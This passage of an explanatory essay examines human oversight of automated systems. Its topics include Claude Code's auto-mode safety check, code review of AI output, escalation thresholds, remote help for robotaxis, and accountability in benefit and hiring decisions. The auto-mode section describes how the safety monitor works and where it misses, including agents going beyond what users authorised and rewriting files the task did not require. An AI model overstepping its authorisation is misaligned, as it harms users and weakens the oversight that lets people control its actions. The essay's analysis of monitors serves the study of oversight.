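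### When software approves the steps

Many users had stopped approving individual steps before any company changed its default. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests off. Without an automated check, these users would probably have had no check on those steps. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval without any check played a part in 80 of the 290 incidents.

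On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, the agent carries out actions that pass a safety check. If an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to requesting manual approval.

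The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" without mentioning that this could involve overwriting the code's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so they can still help by stating the limits clearly in advance.

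*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. An agent with permission to edit a folder might rewrite ten files when the user wanted a change to one. Limits on access therefore aren't enough, and someone has to check the finished work for changes the task didn't require.

Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review on "high-stakes infrastructure", and it would arguably be a step backwards for someone who examines every action. The approval experiment suggests that few people do so. Carefully approving individual actions makes most sense for the few with serious consequences, such as changing a live database, where the person has a reason to stop and read.

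### Reviewing code written by AI

Once people stop approving each step an agent takes, more depends on how well they check the finished work. Software teams already had a procedure for this, in which developers submit proposed changes as a pull request, which colleagues inspect before merging it into the shared code. AI has greatly increased the number and size of pull requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The total number more than tripled compared with early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

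| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review, and the extra pull requests did not receive it. Since the total tripled, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

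Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The share of the company's code changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss security holes and code that works now but is hard to change later, both of which reviewers are supposed to catch.

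People also pay less attention to each change in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in repositories for AI research and development, human comments per thousand lines of code fell between early 2024 and June 2026. They fell to 36% of their initial level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for those without. The growing volume of code may therefore also reduce attention to human-written changes, although some pull requests without traces may have involved AI.

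Some of the gaps in review of agents' code look deliberate. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they decided what to review based on risk. Review of agents' changes was also becoming more common over time.

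AI-written code has also changed the code reviewer's job. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Among those who compared their reviews with those they did before AI-written code, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This shift is partly a benefit of AI tools, which remove small errors, and partly forced on reviewers who no longer have time to read every line.

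Reviewers used to decide how closely to read code partly based on who had written it. One developer said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how much of it the author has checked. Another interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Nearly half of respondents said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said this had become rarer. When authors can't explain a change, they have passed the job of supervising the agent to a colleague who knows less about the task.

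Some problems with code review did not get worse. More respondents said that missing context in pull request descriptions had become less common than said it had become more common, perhaps because AI can write the descriptions. The survey also found no clear change in how often reviewers found problems that the author should have caught, although several interviewees complained about such problems. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so they may have seen more of these problems than most reviewers.

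AI reviewers have not removed the bottleneck. In the survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given time if GitHub's AI had reviewed them than if they had no AI review. The AI may have exposed their faults, or the projects involved may have been less interested in bots' work.

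When respondents chose their top two remedies, the most common choice (27%) was for authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else. The second most common was to give reviewers more information about what a change was meant to do. Both remedies return the first check to the person who set the agent's task. Newman and colleagues measured only what developers found helpful, not whether fewer faults got through.

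Organisations disagree about how much human review to keep. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while the open-source project Debian requires human review of every pull request. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took a position in between, arguing that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product should do.

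That condition is hard to meet because tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. Some developers in the same study took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others trusted an answer more when two agents agreed on it, although both agents might miss the same errors. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the intended problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code.

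## Handling exceptions: the cases the machine hands back

Designers often use escalation to deal with cases that tests did not anticipate. In escalation, an AI system hands a case to a person because a rule requires it or because the system's confidence is low. This directs human effort to where the machine is weakest, but the person stops seeing ordinary cases and may have to take over a difficult one halfway through.

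### How a case reaches a person

The simplest kind of escalation follows a fixed rule, such as sending every insurance claim above $10,000 to a person. This rule is easy to understand and audit, but it ignores how difficult a claim is, so a routine claim for $12,000 goes to a person while a suspicious one for $9,000 does not.

A confidence threshold takes account of a case's difficulty, but only as the system estimates it. The system hands the case to a person if its estimated chance of being right is too low. A more elaborate method, learning to defer, trains the system to predict whether the person would do better.

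The people affected can also ask for a human, for instance by pressing a help button in a driverless taxi or appealing against a refused claim. This can work even when the system hasn't detected a problem, but it depends on people noticing an error and having a reason to object. A claimant who receives too much money is unlikely to appeal, and one who doesn't know the rules may accept a wrong refusal.

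### Setting the threshold

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 benefit claims, and a person could decide any of them instead.

| AI's confidence | Claims | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 7 | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 12 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 20 |

If the AI decides everything, it makes 67 errors. Handing the low-confidence claims to a person cuts the total to 47, or one fewer error for every five claims the person handles. Handing over the medium-confidence claims as well cuts it to 39, but this triples the person's workload and removes only one error per 25 additional claims. Handing over everything raises the total to 46, because the person is less accurate than the AI on the high-confidence claims.

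At either threshold, the seven high-confidence errors go through. The person never sees those claims, so even a skilled reviewer can't catch them. Someone can find them only through random checks, complaints or later consequences. A short queue of escalated cases may therefore mean that the system is very accurate, or that it assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo may be a real example of machines failing to hand back exceptions they don't recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The report leaves open whether any of the cars requested help, but a car that hasn't recognised a closure wouldn't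 request help with it.

Waymo updated the software and made more remote help available in construction zones. California still barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026 because they kept entering active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

A confidence threshold also ignores how well the person would do. Handing over a case is worthwhile only if:

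(AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time

On the low-confidence claims, the AI errs 40% of the time and the person 20%. If the person also erred 40% of the time, handing over those claims would not reduce errors, however unsure the AI was. Learning-to-defer methods are meant to estimate both error rates. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated predicting and deciding when to hand over as a single problem, using a model of the human expert's performance.

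To do this, the system needs records of how the experts decided past cases, and those records can go out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) develops such a method and acknowledges that its analysis does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. Escalation can cause both, because it changes which cases people practise on and how many arrive at once.

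### The same person with harder cases

A hypothetical claims officer handles 1,000 cases a month, 900 easy and 100 hard. The officer errs on 1% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, making 29 errors, or 2.9% of the total. When an AI system takes over the easy cases, the officer's error rate rises to 20%, even though they are as skilled as before. The table assumes that an easy case takes 5 minutes and a hard one 30.

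| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the officer handles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Officer's errors | 29 | 20 |
| Officer's error rate | 2.9% | 20% |
| Hours of work | 125 | 50 |
| Average time per case | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

The officer's and the AI's error rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of case. A manager who looks only at error rates will conclude that the officer has become seven times worse and, if the AI errs on 1% of the easy cases, that the AI is 20 times as accurate as the officer, although the officer did equally well on those cases. A fair comparison would test both on the same kind of case, and a fair judgement of the whole arrangement would count everyone's errors, which still come to 29.

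Staffing by the number of cases would also be a mistake. In this example, the AI has taken 90% of the cases but only 60% of the working hours. If the employer cut the officer's hours by 90%, the officer would have 12.5 hours to do 50 hours of work.

Paying per case causes a similar problem. At $5 a case, the officer used to earn $40 an hour and would now earn $10 an hour for doing only the hardest part of the old job. The employer would have to pay $20 a case to keep hourly earnings the same. Targets for average handling time would also need to change, or they would push the officer to rush the cases that most need thought.

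The officer now practises on a tenth as many cases. The lost cases are all easy ones, so losing them may do little harm, unless people learn to spot unusual claims by handling ordinary ones. If the officer's error rate on hard cases rose from 20% to 25%, the officer would make five more errors a month. To keep the total at 29, the AI could then make only four errors on its 900 cases.

The employer might not notice this decline. Someone with a true error rate of 20% will make about 12 to 28 errors in most batches of 100, so a rise of five could easily be chance. Filling the officer's 125 hours with hard cases from elsewhere would give the officer more practice on them and the employer more data, but it would leave no easy cases to break up the day.

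### Taking over at short notice

A claims officer can usually read the file before deciding, but a driver or pilot may have to act while still working out what is happening. In this kind of sudden takeover, which Bainbridge warned about, they need to notice the request, find out what the machine was doing and why it stopped, rebuild their situation awareness and get back the feel of the controls.

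*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers of partly automated cars took, on average, a little under three seconds to take over control. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

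These averages can be misleading, partly because people differ a lot. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. A car that allowed only the average time would give the slower drivers too little.

Second, a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet be driving well. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 100 metres in three seconds and more than a kilometre in 40. Most of these measurements come from simulators, where a mistake has no physical consequences and participants may expect something to happen.

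The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how even trained professionals can fail when they take over from a machine. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest.

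The aircraft was still flyable, and keeping its angle and engine power steady would probably have been enough until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

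The failure that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the pilots of reliable information. This is likely in other systems too, because machines often hand back control when their data is bad. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid, and it could restart when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

Lack of practice also played a part. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The design of the warnings, the training and the pilots' actions all contributed to the crash, so automation alone did not cause it. The crash is an example of how a takeover can go wrong, but other crews had coped with similar losses of airspeed on the same type of aircraft, so it doesn't show how often takeovers fail.

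### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so most companies avoid sudden takeovers. The vehicle keeps driving itself or stops, sends a question to a remote worker, and waits for advice. Aurora's driverless trucks follow the same principle, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

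Waymo told US senator Edward Markey, in reply to the same request, that its agents do not watch particular cars. A car's request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Most of the time, the car resolves the problem before the agent answers, and it can reject the agent's advice.

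Some companies give remote staff more control. Remote staff at the Chinese company Baidu steer, brake and accelerate its cars with vehicle-like controls, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. A low speed limit makes sense because a remote driver has to work out what is happening around the car from a delayed video feed.

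Companies' published staffing figures are hard to compare. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. By June the fleet had reached 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Pony.ai, a Chinese company, told investors in *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was confident of reaching 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of 2025.

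Goldman Sachs estimates that there are currently six vehicles per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035, Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Part of the gap between this estimate and Waymo's ratio may come from counting all employees instead of those on duty. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo's 70 agents on duty would imply a workforce of about 300, or one person for every ten vehicles.

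All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them on their own. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed a car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that as well.

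The staffing figures set an upper limit on Waymo's use of human help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, including time spent waiting for requests. That is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 paid trips the company was then providing weekly, so people were clearly not guiding the cars most of the way. But the cars may still have needed the help, since a ten-second answer may decide whether a trip can continue.

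There is some evidence that the mix of requests changes as the cars improve. Motional reports in its reply that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because the cars have learned to get around them. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

Like the claims officer, remote agents could look worse if only the harder questions reach them. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain.

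### Two ways remote help has failed

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly referred a decision to a human, who gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how the empty car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

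The companies emphasise that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. This can work when the car detects the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much weaker protection when the advice answers the question the car was unsure about. In this incident, the car could have waited or asked a second person, but it had no better information on which to overrule the agent. The investigators had not yet determined why the agent answered wrongly.

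The second failure was a lack of capacity. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

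The city reported more serious problems. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to operating vehicles.

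Average demand is a poor guide to staffing. Suppose each agent covers 40 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agent is busy for 20 minutes an hour. If a power cut means every car needs help every ten minutes, the agent gets two hours of work every hour, and the queue keeps growing. The service may need staff who seem idle on a normal day to handle an emergency.

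Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stalled cars also blocked one another, so clearing a street could require moving them in a particular order. Stanford CIS notes that this may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

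In a simulation of road works, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 people two minutes to guide one to four cars that all asked for help at the same time. Participants could handle several requests, but less well than one. They preferred choosing from paths the system suggested to drawing a route or placing points on a map. The participants were not professional operators and there was no transmission delay, so the results can't provide a safe staffing ratio for a real fleet.

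After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this lowers the confidence a car needs to act alone. It should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but the cars will also make more decisions that nobody checks. That may be a sensible trade-off, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed.

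### What is left on the desk

Remote assistance is also office work, and at Pony.ai much of it has become customer service. Several of the company's assistants told Wong in interviews that the cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now usually drive around it. The assistants now spend more of their time on unusual cases and on passengers.

Some of those cases are demanding. One assistant, whom Wong calls Yu Fei, took a call from an angry passenger and realised the passenger was frightened. The car had made a normal U-turn through fast traffic, and it was the passenger's first driverless trip. During a hailstorm in Beijing, the cars pulled over automatically, and Yu spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the people inside. Yu described it as "tense and incredibly busy".

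Much of the remaining work is easy, however. Yu spends a large part of the day reminding riders to fasten their seat belts and close the doors, and a colleague calls people who have left their earphones behind. In the claims example, by contrast, every remaining case was hard. The assistants handle whatever the car can't do, including simple tasks that require a human voice.

The interviews are weak evidence about how well people cope. Pony.ai supplied photographs for the article, the assistants were still its employees, and most of those interviewed had moved up to leading teams or training others. Wong gives no figures for errors, stress or staff turnover, so it is unclear whether the job has become harder overall.

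The change will probably affect newcomers most. Two of the current team leaders started in 2022, when many cars still had safety staff on board and asked for help with routine obstacles. New assistants get far fewer of those easy requests to learn from. To prepare them for a job that exists mainly to handle exceptions, Pony.ai gives them about a month of training and then typically six months of one-to-one supervision by an experienced operator.

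## Ethical judgement and responsibility: the work of the overseer

People who review an AI system's output or take over its difficult cases mostly look for mistakes. An overseer also has to decide whether anyone should act on a correct output.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best in a simulated job or repay the most of a simulated loan. The models that used gender and nationality were right about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for those that ignored them. The researchers had no separate test data, so the true gap may be different. If the gap is real, an employer who cared only about accuracy would choose a model that marks women down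 for being women. Comparing its predictions with results would not expose the problem, because accurate predictions can still discriminate.

### What an overseer has to weigh

Unfairness is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women. Each of the 150 rejections may look reasonable to someone who reads the files one at a time, and the gap is visible only in the totals for men and women. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from longer-term oversight, which uses data from many decisions.

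The overseer also has to judge whether an action is proportionate to its purpose and to the evidence. A fraud flag that is right 70% of the time is a good reason to ask a claimant for a payslip but a poor reason to seize their wages. The overseer therefore has to know what will happen after they approve a flag and how easily someone could undo it.

The circumstances of the person affected can make a sound output useless. In an example from Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. The estimate may be right for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion. The doctor can correct for this only if they know that the patient would refuse.

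Finally, somebody has to decide whether to use the system at all. A caseworker may see that it is harming people but usually can't switch it off, and the managers with that authority seldom meet those people. Ethical oversight can therefore fail even if everyone involved is conscientious.

### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Laws and policies often require a human without making that person's purpose clear. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, distinguishes nine roles. The list isn't meant to be complete, and one person can have several roles at once. The examples in the table are set in an imaginary office where software flags benefit claimants for fraud.

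| Role | Why the person is there | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, adapt general rules to a particular case or counter bias | Notices that the software has confused two people with the same name |
| Resilience | To limit the damage when the system breaks down | Halts all penalties after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for decisions | Explains why the agency wants its money back |
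| Dignitary | To treat those affected as people rather than data | Listens to the claimant before deciding |
| Accountability | To answer for the result | Signs the decision and defends it on appeal |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks | Appears in the agency's policy as the "human reviewer" |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Makes the software wait for a signature |
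| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Stays employed, whether or not the review helps |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Enters the claimant's answers and translates the jargon |

Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, a legislator could reasonably want a judge to pass sentence even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. The roles also require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies a decision must understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and a person who takes the blame only has to be present.

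Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role the human in the loop should play, because otherwise nobody can tell whether that person is succeeding. They also warn that professionals may defend their jobs by claiming to catch errors. That claim may be true, but it needs testing, because a doctor's involvement could instead make results worse for patients.

### One benefits decision

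Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a fraud-detection system, MIDAS, that could work without human involvement. It flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they didn't reply, it began taking their tax refunds and wages. As Crootof and colleagues recount, a later audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different from the start, so human review may not explain the whole gap. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

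How much the overseer helps depends on how the job is designed. Imagine a cleaner who reports earning $300 in a week, while the employer's records show $600 because the employer paid two weeks' wages together. The software flags the cleaner for fraud and passes the case to a caseworker.

The agency might worry most about prejudice and inconsistent decisions. It could hide the cleaner's name and background and let the caseworker override a flag only if the records contradict it. This would make some kinds of bias less likely. But the caseworker never hears about the late payment and, because the records support the flag, confirms a false accusation. The design helps correct bias but prevents oversight from fulfilling its dignitary role and the part of its corrective role that concerns individual circumstances.

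Suppose instead that the caseworker meets the cleaner and explains the finding but has no power to change it. The cleaner spends the morning trying to persuade someone who can't help, even though the agency can now give reasons and appears to have granted a hearing. Crootof and colleagues compare the caseworker's position to that of a clerk who can only say "that's all the computer will let me do."

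Giving the caseworker both the final decision and responsibility for it solves that problem but can create another. If the agency disciplines caseworkers who let fraud through but not those who penalise innocent people, agreeing with the software is the safest choice, so accountability discourages caseworkers from correcting its errors.

Requiring a signature before the agency seizes wages protects the cleaner, but requiring one before it restores payments could leave the cleaner unable to pay the rent. The agency would do better to delay only the penalty, let the caseworker hear the cleaner's case and cancel the penalty, and judge caseworkers on both kinds of mistake.

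### Do overseers correct discrimination?

The Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory recommendations. In 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers against the clock, to simulate a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

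About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Those without AI tended to favour women over comparable men. This preference disappeared among those with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men among those with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias against Italian applicants.

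The participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over several thousand choices, this weak influence was enough to reverse the average preference, but a participant reviewing their own 12 choices would have had little chance of noticing it.

EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The second seems less so, because participants followed the generic AI so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone. But they also weakened the effect of the fair AI's recommendations, so they were not specifically correcting bias.

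The pay rules may help explain why the warning had so little effect. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their financial interest therefore conflicted with the warning, as it might in a company that rewards only results. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

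Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a real job, so these effects may be larger or smaller in actual hiring. They are also hard to check against other findings, because studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions remain scarce (Kaya and Bogers, 2026).

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

In an influential 2022 critique, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people can't do what these policies ask. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes flawed algorithms seem legitimate and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. According to a summary by Crootof and colleagues, the failures Green lists include approving decisions without really examining them and deferring too much to machines. Green also raises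 a version of Bainbridge's irony that people are asked to check a system that is supposed to outperform them.

The Joint Research Centre's results support the claim that people often can't provide the protection policymakers expect. Bono's trial supports it too, because security analysts missed more phishing emails after seeing an AI agent's wrong verdicts. But people can provide some protection. Anyone can look up whether a court case exists, and Michigan's reviewed findings were still often wrong, but only about half as often as the automatic ones.

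It is harder to test whether oversight makes bad systems seem legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it. But this doesn't show that the promise of human review leads governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. Michigan ran MIDAS without a human reviewer, so the promise of review can't have been the main excuse for using it.

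Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The decision to use the system would then rest with people who have the authority to refuse it. An agency that approves a good system would still need a caseworker to hear about the cleaner's late wages.

### Blame without control

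Another criticism is that the human operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The instruments showed the valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". But managers had ignored recurring filter problems that helped set off the accident, and designers had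 built a control room that didn't show operators the information they needed most.

Crootof and colleagues describe a more recent case, the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain with another ship, in which ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

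Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but argues that their actions made sense given what they could see, and that the public story left out the people who had determined what the operators saw. Two famous accidents can't show how often this happens, though Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

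However, the last person to handle a decision can deserve blame for it. The Delaware lawyer who filed a brief with invented citations had the training, time and authority to check them. A useful test is whether another competent person with the same information and time would probably have done better. The answer is clearly yes for the lawyer, but much less clear for the helmsmen who couldn't read the display.

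### Meaningful human control

Some defenders of human oversight agree with much of this criticism and conclude that control requires more than a person's presence. The idea of meaningful human control became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that the responsible people consider morally relevant, and to the facts that bear on them. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

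In the benefits case, a late payment is an obvious reason not to accuse someone of fraud, so the whole process has to be able to take it into account. A caseworker who approves flags without hearing claimants doesn't meet this condition. But people could have meaningful control without approving each decision, if they had designed the system to respond to such reasons and someone well informed was responsible for it. This idea partly answers both Green and Elish because it doesn't place all the control and responsibility on the last person in the chain.

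The overseer's work is also demanding. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had a clear warning and complete freedom to choose, but many of them may not have met the last condition, since their pay depended on something other than fairness.

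Chiodo and colleagues also argue that greater human involvement makes it harder to tell who is to blame when something goes wrong. A driver who can only accept or reject a computer's route has little influence on it. A driver who works through the options with the computer has much more influence and can see more of how it arrived at the route, but if the route turns out badly, it is harder to tell whose choice was at fault. Organisations can reduce this problem by naming in advance who must answer for the result, although this doesn't show who caused it.

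### Decisions that a person has to make

Other defenders of human judgement go further and argue that, for some decisions, reviewing a machine's answer is the wrong role for a human. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives the example of a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressively to treat it. More data can't settle this if the relatives disagree about what would count as a good outcome. The patient may also work out what matters to them only by talking with the doctor. Li adds that taking personal responsibility for such a judgement is part of what makes it a judgement, so a doctor's signed diagnosis would be a different social act from an identical one produced by an algorithm.

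Li also claims that AI can't do this kind of work and that better models won't change this. That is the weaker part of the argument, because an AI system might well draft a sensible plan that takes the family's disagreement into account. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on this claim, because even if the plan were excellent, the patient could still want it to come from someone who had listened to them, could have decided otherwise and would answer for the choice. If so, a doctor who signs the AI's plan after a quick look hasn't given the patient what they wanted.

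One objection is that societies choose how to assign responsibility. A company could answer for an automated decision as a manufacturer answers for a faulty product. That might be enough for a parking fine, but it seems less adequate for a prison sentence, where the person affected has a stronger claim to a hearing. Crootof and colleagues make a similar distinction, observing that an incoming missile has no claim to have a human decide whether to shoot it down. The argument therefore supports having humans make some decisions, but not adding a reviewer to every automated process.

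### Human review of military targets

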